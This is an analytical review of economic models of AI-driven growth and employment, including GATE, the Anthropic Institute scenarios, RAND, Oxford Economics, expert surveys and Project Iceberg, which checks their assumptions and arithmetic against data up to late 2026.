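In GATE, a single imaginary decision-maker, which economists call a social planner, runs the world economy in place of firms and investors. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research, and divides computing power between training and running AI systems. The planner aims to make the representative household's consumption over time as valuable as possible. Each year's consumption counts for about 5 percent less than the previous year's. An extra dollar of consumption also counts for less when the household is richer,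 about one twenty-eighth as much if it is ten times as rich.

To find the best plan, the program starts by guessing every decision over 160 years, 800 numbers in all. It then repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction improves the total, a method called gradient descent. The planner therefore knows from the first day how every investment will turn out, which is more foresight than real investors have. The firms in the Austrian model have too little foresight, because they only extend past trends.

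Epoch AI used a planner to avoid guessing how AI markets will develop. In a largely favourable review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub points out that if markets were complete and competitive, they would reach the planner's solution anyway, except for research whose benefits spill over to other firms. The planner's solution cannot show how far real markets are from that ideal.

### What the model projected

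Epoch AI's summary of *GATE* reports three main results. Investment in computing may exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its level when the summary was written. Even with modest returns to research, the world can build enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks. During automation, economic growth is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent, or roughly 6 to 60 percent a year.

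In the default run, the planner immediately gives about 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development, before AI produces much. The summary calls this unrealistic.

In June 2025, two of the developers gave more detail in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). In their simulations, the best investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, and the default run has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027. Growth can exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Reaching 30 percent growth, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

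The figure for 2027 attracted the most criticism. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin said on their podcast that the chance of growth that fast in 2027 was about one in a thousand, and reading the paper hardly changed their minds (Benzell and Fradkin, 2025). Potlogea and Ho agree that the figure is extremely unlikely to be right.

### Investment and growth through late 2026

Actual investment has risen fast but is far below the planner's $25 trillion. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected in October to spend $720 to $740 billion on capital in 2026, or about 0.7 percent of the $110 trillion that GATE uses for world output. That total leaves out other investors and includes things that have little to do with AI, such as warehouses, but even twice as much would be less than a fifteenth of the $25 trillion.

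The direction of spending fits GATE better than the amount does. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending nearly tripled in two years. If it kept growing at that pace, it would pass 10 percent of 2024 world output around 2031. GATE's investment prediction would then be several years early, though it's far from certain that spending can grow so fast for so long. Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, which is a small example of the delays that GATE's cost formula is meant to represent.

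World growth was a little over 3 percent in 2025, close to the recent average, and forecasters expected about the same for 2026. The projection for 2027 could still come true, but only if world growth rises about sevenfold within a year.

Epoch AI describes GATE's results as forecasts conditional on the chosen settings, not as its own view of the future. This is a reasonable defence of the growth figure, since the world did not make the investments that lead to that growth in the model. But it is not a defence of the investment figure, which the model itself calculates and which was wrong in the first year of the default run. Someone could test the rest of the model separately by feeding in actual spending and comparing the resulting growth with the data.

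### Where the unrealistic results come from

The planner spends so much partly because the reward is enormous and certain. Potlogea and Ho put the world's total pay for labour at about $50 trillion a year. If full automation were worth that much every year, and an extra $25 trillion now would bring it one year closer, someone sure of this should spend the money. With only a 20 percent chance of success, the expected gain would be $10 trillion, which is too little to justify spending $25 trillion.

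The planner also faces no competitors. The default starting stock of chips can perform about 10^28 operations a year, and AI starts taking over new tasks when the largest training run reaches about that size. A planner who uses most of the world's chips for a single run can reach that size almost at once. In reality, rival companies divide the chips and repeat much of each other's training. Benzell would divide the training figures by five, for the five leading laboratories, but thinks this might delay the results by only a year. Companies also cannot expect to keep all the benefits of what they build, whereas the planner keeps them all for the household.

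GATE also leaves out the robots that physical tasks would require. Its digital workers are perfect substitutes for people at any task within AI's reach, including physical ones, and need only computing power. With the default settings, a worker for a task in the middle of the ranking needs about $32 worth of chips once a large enough system exists. That may be plausible for drafting letters, but laying bricks also requires a machine that someone has to build. Benzell and Fradkin compare building such equipment to replacing the world's cars with electric ones, which is taking decades. Benzell guesses that AI could do perhaps a quarter of all work without new equipment, and thinks that growth of 20 percent by 2027 would require automating all of it.

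GATE's treatment of complementary tasks is another weak point. A single number, *ρ*, sets how easily tasks can substitute for each other, and it is the same for every pair in the world economy. Benzell asks how anyone would measure it for trimming a hedge and driving a bus. The default of −0.65 comes from a review of studies on a different question, how easily capital replaces labour. Benzell suggests values that allow less substitution, because a few irreplaceable tasks are enough to hold back the rest. As the table shows, such values can greatly reduce the gains from partial automation.

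Because it has no markets, GATE also has no wages, prices or interest rates, which might have exposed the problem sooner. In a market version with the same household, the interest rate after inflation would be roughly

5% + 1.45 × growth of consumption per person.

If people expected consumption to grow by 20 percent a year, they would want to borrow against their future wealth, which would push the interest rate to about 34 percent. Actual rates in rich countries are in the low single digits. Investors could be wrong about AI, so these low rates are only weak evidence about what AI will do. They are much stronger evidence that investors, who decide how many chips to buy, do not share the planner's expectations.

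### What the uncertainty option changes

GATE has three optional settings that make its projections more conservative. One prevents workers from moving to other tasks. Another, the "R&D wedge", makes the planner underestimate the returns to research, as a company might if competitors could copy its results. The third makes the planner unsure how much of the economy AI can ever automate.

In Epoch AI's example of the third option, the planner starts with a 50 percent chance that AI can never do more than half of all tasks, a 30 percent chance that the limit is 80 percent of tasks, and a 20 percent chance that there is no limit. Once AI does more than half of all tasks, the planner rules out the first possibility and splits its 50 percentage points equally between the other two, which gives 55 and 45 percent. The equation in the paper instead follows the standard rule for updating probabilities,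 which keeps the ratio of 30 to 20 and gives 60 and 40 percent.

Uncertainty about AI makes the planner invest less, but still far more than companies do in reality. Potlogea and Ho report that the R&D wedge alone barely changes investment in 2025. When they also had the planner assign a 50 percent chance to AI never doing more than 30 percent of tasks, the share of output going to AI fell from 24 percent to about 15 percent. Investment at that level is still over twenty times what the four big companies planned to spend in 2026. With all three options turned on, growth is 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

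In the third option, the most optimistic possibility the planner considers always turns out to be true. In the example, AI always ends up doing every task, even though the planner gave this only a 20 percent chance at the start. Users can set the highest limit below 100 percent, but AI then always reaches that limit. The option can therefore show what happens when investors are too cautious about a technology that succeeds, but not what happens when they borrow heavily for one that stalls, which a finance ministry would also want to know.

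### Criticism from both directions

Golub calls GATE an "impressive achievement", recommends publication, and praises the separate treatment of chips and software, which affect investment differently. The main criticism is that *ρ* never changes. AI that now makes experienced staff more productive might later supervise or replace them, so the relationship between people and AI could change completely during the period the model covers. Golub thinks many of the qualitative results might not hold if *ρ* varied over time or between parts of the economy. This is more serious than an objection to the 2027 figure, because Epoch AI asks readers to rely on the qualitative results.

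Golub also wanted taxes and subsidies in the model, and questioned whether society spends too little on AI research. Companies ignore some of its benefits to others, but they also ignore some of the risks, such as political instability or the misuse of biological knowledge, so slower development could be better for society. The model's planner counts only consumption, so it never has a reason to slow down.

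Benzell and Fradkin tried to find settings without a boom and could not. Even with the most pessimistic values that the website allowed, they got 10 percent growth in 2030. Epoch AI argues that the results are robust, but a model that produces a boom at every permitted setting may also have the boom built into it. Keepin's test of small input changes does not distinguish between these explanations here. Epoch AI recommends the same kind of small change for a narrower purpose, checking whether a surprising result is just an error in the search for the best plan.

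Other critics think GATE's projections are too cautious. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects in his review, *Comments from Ryan*, that the model in effect ignores AI that is faster or better than people, which could speed up AI research or find quicker ways to build chip factories. Even the aggressive preset on the website showed much slower change than Greenblatt considers most likely. The model also leaves out AI's effects on science and technology in general. *GATE* gives a partly practical reason, which is that including these effects would often produce growth without limit, and the program could not handle that.

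Both groups could be right about different periods. Building robots and factories and reorganising companies takes time, so leaving these out makes the model's projected growth too fast in the first few years. Leaving out new inventions could make its projected growth too slow later on. The data so far support only the first criticism, because the second concerns AI systems and a stage of automation that have not arrived.

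### The case for reading it qualitatively

Epoch AI asks readers to treat the results as a description of how AI development might work, and not to rely on the numbers. Potlogea and Ho say that because of the model, they now think large accelerations in growth happen more easily than they had expected, even with bottlenecks, and that the world may be investing far too little in AI. They don't predict explosive growth, and argue only against people who are almost certain that it will or won't happen, including economists with very low growth estimates, such as Daron Acemoglu.

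The GATE modellers openly acknowledge a problem with correcting the model. Each new bottleneck brings the results closer to what people consider plausible, and at some point the modellers are just choosing the answer they want. They therefore left the three cautious settings off by default. That choice is honest, but it makes the default run a poor starting point for anyone who takes it as the central case.

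Their first conclusion, that growth could pass 20 percent while people still do most tasks, has some value because it isn't obvious, and GATE shows a consistent set of assumptions under which it would happen. How much this should change anyone's mind depends on *ρ*, on how easily workers can move and above all on how fast automation goes, and there is little evidence about any of these. The conclusion that growth eventually explodes is much less informative, because fast growth follows almost directly once digital workers can do everything and more chips mean more workers.

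The second conclusion is weaker. Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain why actual investment is so much lower than in the model, and they accept that investors may know something that GATE leaves out. When a model differs from the world by a factor of thirty, a mistake in the model is usually the likelier explanation. Potlogea and Ho still think the result should count slightly in favour of more investment. But the investment figure depends on the same assumption of perfect foresight and the same omission of robots that make the growth figure unbelievable.

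A qualitative reading also makes GATE harder to refute, as it did for World3. But even on a generous reading, the model would be wrong about bottlenecks if AI were doing 30 or 40 percent of the world's tasks and growth had stayed near 3 percent for several years. Checking this requires a measure of how much work AI does across the economy, and no statistical office publishes one. GATE's starting value of 10 percent is a rough estimate that Epoch AI obtained partly by working backwards from the share of world output spent on computing.

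## Scenario models of AI growth and jobs, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, economists have also published models much simpler than GATE. Their results depend so directly on how much work AI does that a pocket calculator is enough to reproduce many of them.

### One formula, two answers

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu of MIT and the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula to estimate how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Over ten years, Acemoglu's answer was 0.66 percent and Aghion and Bunel's was 6.8 percent. The formula is

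productivity gain = exposed share × profitable share × cost saving × labour share.

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists four inputs for Acemoglu's estimate of the productivity gain from AI. In that estimate, AI could technically do or help with tasks that make up 20 percent of GDP, and using it pays off for 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of the economy. On these tasks, AI cuts labour costs by 27 percent, and labour makes up 53.5 percent of the total cost. Multiplying the four inputs gives a gain of 0.66 percent (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066). The table replaces Acemoglu's inputs, one at a time, with Aghion and Bunel's.

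| Input replaced | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.66% |
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

The first two inputs alone account for a factor of 6.5 out of the total factor of ten.

Three of Acemoglu's inputs came from early evidence. The exposed share relied on ratings of what GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could do. The profitable share came from a study of image recognition. The cost saving was the average from two experiments with early assistants for writing and customer service. The article *Eureka all day long* objects that the resulting figure of about 5 percent of tasks rests partly on research from 2023, when AI was less capable. Acemoglu (2024) argued that most effects within a decade must come from existing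 technologies and improvements to them.

The cost saving has held up fairly well against newer evidence. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts its scenarios from savings of 26 to 36 percent, based on field trials and leading firms. The exposed share, however, now looks too low. In late 2025, tasks for which people made significant use of a single AI system, Anthropic's Claude, already made up about 14 percent of work, even with assistance counted at only half weight. Actual use is still well below the profitable share, since Korinek and colleagues estimate that people use AI only about one time in ten on tasks where it could help. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent is therefore a reasonable projection for AI that stays near its 2023 level, but a poor forecast for 2034.

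### The Anthropic Institute model

Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company that makes Claude. Their model covers the US economy month by month until the start of 2030. It classes 62 percent of workers as "cognitive", meaning they work in management, professional, sales or office jobs. In the model, AI does not directly affect the tasks of other workers, such as builders and cooks.

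The productivity calculation is essentially Acemoglu's. In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of the work people do, they use it for 40 percent of that work, and each use makes a task about 36 percent cheaper (0.45 in logarithms). With a labour share of 0.6, productivity rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. AI is involved in 12 percent of all the work that people used to do alone. That share is 4 percent in the modest scenario, close to Acemoglu's 4.6, and 30 percent in the extreme scenario, which is what Aghion and Bunel's first two inputs imply.

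When AI displaces people from a task completely, the whole wage for that task goes to the owners of capital, even if the firm saves very little. New tasks for people can replace some of the lost ones. In the substantial scenario, AI works without a person in three quarters of cases, and one new task appears for every four that people lose. Labour's share of income should therefore fall by roughly 0.12 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 7 percent of its value, from 60 to 56 percent of national income. The full simulation adds little to the assumptions for this result. It gives 59.4, 56.1 and 45.2 percent for the three scenarios, and the multiplication gives 59.4, 56.0 and 43.8.

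The model needs more assumptions to produce unemployment. Wages for cognitive work fall only gradually, so firms lay off people they would have kept at lower pay. Those workers can look for other kinds of jobs, but their search is only 17 percent as effective as that of someone from the field. That figure comes from past job changes and applies in the modest scenario. Korinek and colleagues lower it to 8 and 4 percent in the other two scenarios because they argue that switching gets harder when many people try at once. Employers in the growing occupations also take time to open new positions.

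| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
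| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

GDP rises by more than productivity because automated work needs more capital, such as chips and data centres. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so the owners of capital receive almost all of the gain. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take transfers of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined.

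### Where the extreme figures come from

Two settings with little evidence behind them have a large effect on the extreme scenario. One is how quickly cognitive wages adjust. The model closes half of the gap each year, but economists have no agreed value for this rate. If wages adjust immediately, cognitive unemployment is only 2.6 percent, but cognitive wages are 42 percent lower than without AI. If half the adjustment takes about seven years, cognitive unemployment reaches 24 percent and wages end up slightly higher than without AI. The 17.9 percent unemployment in the table is one point in this wide range, though cognitive workers lose heavily throughout it.

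The other setting is how readily investors supply capital, and it determines whether AI raises or lowers the average wage in the model. In the main version of the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than without AI. It is 9.2 percent lower than without AI if capital is much scarcer, and 30 percent higher if capital is available without limit at today's return.

The paper leaves out robots, recessions, financial crises and political reactions. It also ignores the further layoffs that could follow when unemployed people spend less. It assumes that all workers in a group earn the same wage, and that those who switch groups immediately earn the new group's wage despite their inexperience. Most of these simplifications make the transition look easier than it would be. Leaving out robots and the effect of AI research on AI itself could make the growth figures too low.

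The model warrants some care because Anthropic published it, and an AI company benefits when investors and governments expect AI to matter. The paper does publish its equations, include a scenario in which little happens, and assign no probabilities to its three scenarios. Several inputs come from how people use Claude, which is a more specific concern because Claude's users may not resemble other workers.

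Because of the scenarios' names, readers may also treat the middle one as the likely one, although its 5.4 percent growth is faster than in any year of the 1990s boom. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the median answers led to results close to this scenario. This shows that the scenario is near what the public expects, but it is hardly evidence that the scenario will happen.

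### The argument against double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but consider economic growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. They note that even at 4.7 percent a year, an economy doubles in 15 years, while at 16.6 percent it becomes ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30.

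They accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion, as GATE does once machines can replace workers. But they list five assumptions that all have to hold:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates, instead of on things that still need human work or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
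- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

If the five were independent and each had a 60 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be 8 percent. The true chance would be higher because they are not independent. AI good enough to automate most offices could probably automate a lot of research too.

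The extreme scenario builds in the first assumption. AI's share of the work that people used to do alone rises from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to 30 percent at the start of 2030, a 21-fold increase. The model partly allows for the second assumption, since spending shifts towards work that AI has not made cheaper. It leaves out most of the third and all of the fourth.

The fifth condition, explosive research, isn't necessary for a short burst of growth. In the extreme scenario, AI's contribution to research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, and growth still passes 15 percent. This growth can't last because it comes from moving work to AI, and in the model only cognitive work can be moved. The result contradicts Moll and Imas's claim that one year of double-digit growth requires explosive research, but it gives no reason to expect a decade of such growth.

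The two sides are closer than they may seem. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent is near the substantial scenario. They have also bet that annual growth in US GDP per person will stay below 15 percent through 2033, and they would lose only under something like the extreme scenario.

In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), Diane Coyle objects that studies of this kind start from how much more people could produce and rarely address what the extra output would be for. That is a fair criticism of the Anthropic Institute model, which assumes that buyers exist for everything the economy can make.

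### RAND and Oxford Economics

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study, compares two futures up to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people, while in Agent World it can completely replace workers and researchers, and firms can make as many copies of it as their computing power allows. Sytsma ran the model many times with different settings, and Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, or 2.6 points in the median run.

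In different places, the report puts Agent World's economy in 2045 at three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times the size of Tool World's. But growing 3.8 percentage points faster each year for 20 years would make it only about 2.1 times as large, and the median growth advantage would make it about 1.7 times as large. Averages over the runs can be higher because Agent World becomes larger by several orders of magnitude in a few of them, so the median run is the better summary.

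Sytsma acknowledges that Agent World's lead follows mostly from the set-up, because only Tool World is limited by human population growth. The size of the lead depends most on how much computing power an AI worker needs and how much the economy invests in computing. The model also assumes that developers have made the agents safe, so it estimates the potential value of autonomy but not its risks.

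The forecasting company Oxford Economics gets a far narrower range. *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact* (Santaniello and Moroz, 2026) describes three settings the company added to its model of the world economy: how many tasks AI can do, how many it actually does, and whether it helps workers or replaces them. In the baseline, AI makes the US economy 3.5 percent more productive within ten years.

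| Scenario | World growth per year in the 2030s |
|---|---|
| Disappointment: slower adoption, smaller gains | about 2.2% |
| Baseline | 2.4% |
| Disruption: fast adoption, lasting unemployment | 2.8% |
| Breakthrough: fast adoption, little unemployment | close to 3% |

The last two scenarios have similar productivity gains, so the difference of about 0.2 points between them shows the effect of lost jobs on household spending. The Anthropic Institute model omits this effect. The range is narrow because Oxford Economics assumes that even the breakthrough scenario mainly brings forward gains from generative AI, after which growth returns to normal. None of its settings describes an AI that can do nearly everything.

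### Asking experts instead

These scenarios don't include a judgement of how likely each one is, but a survey can supply it. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first overall and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

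The Forecasting Research Institute's study summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 percent chance and the rapid one 14 percent. It also reports their median forecasts for 2050.

| | Overall | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Share of adults working or looking for work | 58% | 55% |

The participation rate was 62.6 percent in 2025. The economists attributed about half of the fall under rapid progress, or 10 million jobs, to AI. They were also very unsure, with 80 percent ranges for 2050 under rapid progress of 1 to 7 percent for growth and 45.5 to 61 percent for participation.

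These conditional forecasts can help separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about economics. Suppose two economists, Ann and Bob, both expect 2 percent growth without rapid AI progress. Ann gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and thinks it would bring 3 percent growth, so her overall forecast is 2.1 percent. Bob gives it a 30 percent chance and thinks it would bring 8 percent growth, so his is 3.8 percent. If Ann accepted Bob's view of AI progress, her forecast would rise to 2.3 percent. If she instead accepted his view of the economics, it would rise to 2.6 percent, so more of their disagreement is about economics.

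Karger and colleagues did this calculation more formally, using a variance decomposition of the real answers. Different beliefs about the economic effects of very capable AI explained most of the experts' disagreement about the long run, and different beliefs about the pace of AI progress explained less. Differences within each group were larger than differences between groups. This suggests that better AI systems alone will not settle the argument. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) similarly suggests that the two camps may start from different beliefs about more than AI, since they stayed far apart even with incentives to find common ground.

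Economists expect growth of 3.5 percent in the survey's rapid scenario, compared with 15.4 percent in the Anthropic Institute model's extreme scenario. Yet the rapid scenario describes AI with more abilities, since the extreme scenario excludes physical work. Much of the gap probably comes from adoption. The survey specified only what AI can do, and respondents were told that regulation or integration problems could delay its use. The extreme scenario assumes that people use AI in 60 percent of the cases where it could help.

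The economists' main argument is that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. This is serious evidence for slow adoption, but it comes from the same few precedents that modellers have to rely on. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about a change like this one. Researchers can score the survey's overall forecasts against the actual figures for 2030, which is its great advantage over scenarios that have no probabilities.

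### What US data can and cannot show yet

According to the official jobs report, US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026. That is close to the modest scenario's 3.9 percent for 2030, but it is weak evidence of which scenario is under way, because the three scenarios barely differ until after 2027.

AI has also been lowering unemployment in a way that the Anthropic Institute model omits. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the boom in data centres and AI shares has raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, mostly because people spend more when their shares rise in value. This effect could hide a small amount of displacement. If share prices fell, unemployment would rise for reasons unrelated to automation, and many people would probably blame AI for taking the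 jobs.

Studies of particular groups of workers disagree. In research that Karger and colleagues review, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to other workers after generative AI spread. A Danish study found a similar fall but no link to whether the employer had adopted AI, which suggests that at least part of the fall may have had another cause. Another study found that the overall mix of occupations had hardly changed. The fall among young workers is a plausible early sign of displacement, but the Danish result leaves the evidence too uncertain to favour one scenario.

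Adoption figures are more useful. In the Census Bureau's survey, 18 percent of US firms used AI in late 2025, and in December 2026 *Fortune* reported a share of about a quarter, an increase of roughly 40 percent in a year. In the model, the use of AI on suitable tasks grows by 23, 56 or 89 percent in the year after mid-2026, depending on the scenario, so the increase in the survey falls between the modest and substantial scenarios. The comparison is rough because a firm counts as a user whether it uses AI once a week or all day. If existing users are also using AI more, the true increase is larger.

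The best early evidence would be the share of work that people do with AI or leave entirely to it. The table shows how this share changes over time in the model.

| Scenario | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 4% |
| Substantial | 1.4% | 2.8% | 5.3% | 12% |
| Extreme | 1.4% | 4.5% | 11.6% | 30% |

By mid-2027, AI's share of tasks in the extreme scenario is more than twice its share in the modest one. A large survey that asked workers every few months which tasks they had done, and how, could detect this gap. It would also test Acemoglu's estimate that AI will take on only 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks in a decade. In the substantial scenario, AI passes that level in early 2028. The survey would have to ask whether AI worked alone or helped a person, because that determines how much income moves from workers to owners.

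How easily displaced office workers find other kinds of jobs matters at least as much for unemployment, but researchers can't measure this well until AI has displaced many of them. The total unemployment rate will be the last measure to distinguish the milder scenarios. Even in 2030, it differs by only 0.7 percentage points between the modest and substantial scenarios, and an ordinary economic slowdown could easily raise it by that much.

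## Project Iceberg and its 151 million simulated workers

The scenario models of growth and jobs all depend on an estimate of how much work AI could do. Project Iceberg, which researchers at MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory released in late 2025, estimates this skill by skill for the United States. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of 151 million workers in 923 occupations and about 3,000 counties, with over 32,000 skills and 13,000 AI tools. The model runs on Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Its best-known result is that AI could technically do work worth 11.7 percent of American wages.

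### Matching tools to skills

The skills come mainly from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists how important each skill is to each occupation. The AI tools come from software directories and Zapier, a service that automates office routines. The team chose products that firms can already deploy and did not use the test scores of the newest AI systems.

A language model reads each tool's description and infers which skills the tool can perform. The team gave the model 600 occupations as worked examples, kept 300 for checking, and reviewed the results by hand. They do not report how often the model was right about those 300, although the whole index depends on its inferences. They also did not test how well the tools work. A skill counts as automatable if a language model could use some existing tool for relevant tasks, so a program that reads contracts badly may count as much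 as one that reads them well.

### The index for one occupation

Chopra and colleagues describe the index only in words. It weights each skill by its importance, its prevalence and how automatable it is. One formula that fits this description is

exposure = Σ(*i* × *p* × *a*) / Σ(*i* × *p*),

where *i* is a skill's importance, *p* is its prevalence, taken here as the share of workers who use it, and *a* is 1 if AI can do it and 0 if not. The table applies the formula to an invented occupation, the insurance claims clerk.

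| Skill | Importance (1–5) | Prevalence | Weight | AI can do it | Exposed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing claim forms | 4 | 75% | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Scheduling visits | 2 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calming upset customers | 5 | 60% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspecting damaged cars | 3 | 100% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 10 | | 4 |

The clerks' exposure is 4/10, or 40 percent. If there are 100,000 of them and each earns $50,000, their exposed wages are $2 billion out of $5 billion. The national index is the sum of exposed wages across all occupations, divided by total wages.

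Two billion dollars would pay 40,000 clerks, but this figure measures exposure. It doesn't mean that 40,000 jobs could disappear, because no tool can inspect the cars and clerks would still have to do it. The 40 percent isn't a share of the working day, because the weights measure importance rather than hours.

### The two headline figures

The smaller figure, 2.2 percent of wages or about $211 billion, covers computing and technology occupations, where the team considers AI adoption already visible. Like the larger figure, it measures exposure rather than adoption, although TechInformed reported it as the share of wages that adoption currently affects. The team spreads the $211 billion across 1.9 million workers, or $111,000 each, which is roughly a full salary in technology. Either the method counts nearly all of their work as automatable, or 1.9 million is not the number of people employed.

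The larger figure, 11.7 percent or about $1.2 trillion, extends the method to administrative, financial and professional work but leaves out robots. The paper is unclear about whether this figure includes the 2.2 percent. The dollar amount is slightly too high, since 11.7 percent of the team's $9.4 trillion total for the labour market is $1.1 trillion.

Chopra and colleagues call their 11.7 percent figure a maximum in one place and conservative in another. It may be too high because they assume that a skill AI has shown in one occupation transfers to every other. It may be too low because they count only packaged products. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit. It is well below the exposed shares that Acemoglu (20 percent) and Aghion and Bunel (60 percent) used, even though AI had improved in the meantime. The three estimates define exposure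 differently, which evidently affects the result more than a year or two of technical progress does.

The tool catalogue dates from 2025, but in July 2026 Space Daily's *A 2025 MIT-led study mapped 32,000 skills across 923 occupations* (2026) still presented 11.7 percent as what "current" tools can do.

### Arithmetic, not simulation

The 11.7 percent comes from repeating the calculation in the claims-clerk table for 923 occupations and weighting the results by wages, not from simulating interactions between workers. The calculation needs the number of workers in each occupation and their pay, but it doesn't need 151 million separate agents, and an ordinary computer could do it. Chopra and colleagues write that the paper only establishes the baseline index, which makes no assumptions about adoption, and they leave simulation results to future work.

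This is easy to miss because the paper's abstract introduces the simulation and then immediately gives the figures. In an article about the project, the MIT Media Lab writes that the index measures how exposure compounds across workers, firms and regions, but the index is a weighted average, which involves no compounding. Quartz reported that the study had simulated 151 million workers interacting with AI tools to measure automation potential.

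A simulation could still add a lot by following a dismissed clerk who looks for other work, competes with people from related occupations and spends less at local shops. In the occupational network model of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, this competition is why dispatchers and pharmacy aides fared so differently despite equal exposure.

### What the validation covers

The team ran two checks. In one, they used the skill data to find pairs of similar occupations and compared these with the moves that workers commonly make between occupations. They report 85 percent agreement but define it in two ways. In the text, 85 percent of common moves are between occupations that the method rates as similar. In a figure caption, 85 percent of the pairs rated as similar match observed moves. These figures can differ widely. For example, if the method rated 1,000 pairs as similar and they included 85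 of 100 common moves, agreement would be 85 percent by the text's definition and 8.5 percent by the caption's. The skill data and the moves also both come from O\*NET, which makes the check less independent. Even a perfect score would show only that the skill data describe occupations well, not whether AI can do the work.

The other check compared states' exposure with how much their residents use Claude. The team sorted states into leading, middle and trailing groups on each measure, and 69 percent of states fell into the same group on both. The published counts imply groups of about 13, 25 and 13 states, and random sorting into groups of those sizes would match about 37 percent of states. The agreement is therefore higher than chance would produce, but it concerns only the 2.2 percent index. States with many programmers use Claude more, so counting programmers might have predicted usage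 just as well. The 11.7 percent figure, which made the project famous, has had no comparable test.

Chopra and colleagues also report that the index overrated 18 percent of states relative to their actual use of Claude and underrated 13 percent. They conclude that the index detects exposure before adoption. But the difference is only two or three states. If the groups are the same size on both measures, ranking one state too high forces another too low, so this test can hardly show whether the index tends to overrate or underrate states.

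They also report that GDP, income per person and unemployment each explain less than 5 percent of the differences between states in the larger index, and argue that governments therefore need a new measure. This result shows that the index differs from existing statistics, but not that it is accurate, since a list of random numbers would also be unrelated to GDP.

### Large Population Models and AgentTorch

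The simulation part of the project uses what Chopra (2025), in *Large Population Models*, presents as a faster and more flexible kind of agent-based model. The software is called AgentTorch. At each step it updates every person with a rule of the form

next state = *f*(current state, messages from neighbours, own decision, environment).

In a simulated epidemic, a person's state includes whether they are infected, a message is a possible infection from a contact, the decision is whether to stay at home, and the environment includes how contagious the virus is. In a simulated labour market, a message might be a former colleague's tip about a vacancy.

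AgentTorch uses graphics chips to update millions of simulated people at once. Chopra reports that it simulates New York City's 8.4 million residents in five minutes instead of 50 hours. The software can also calculate how a small change in a parameter would change the results, so it can calibrate a model by gradient descent, the method GATE uses to find its best plan, instead of trying thousands of combinations of parameter values.

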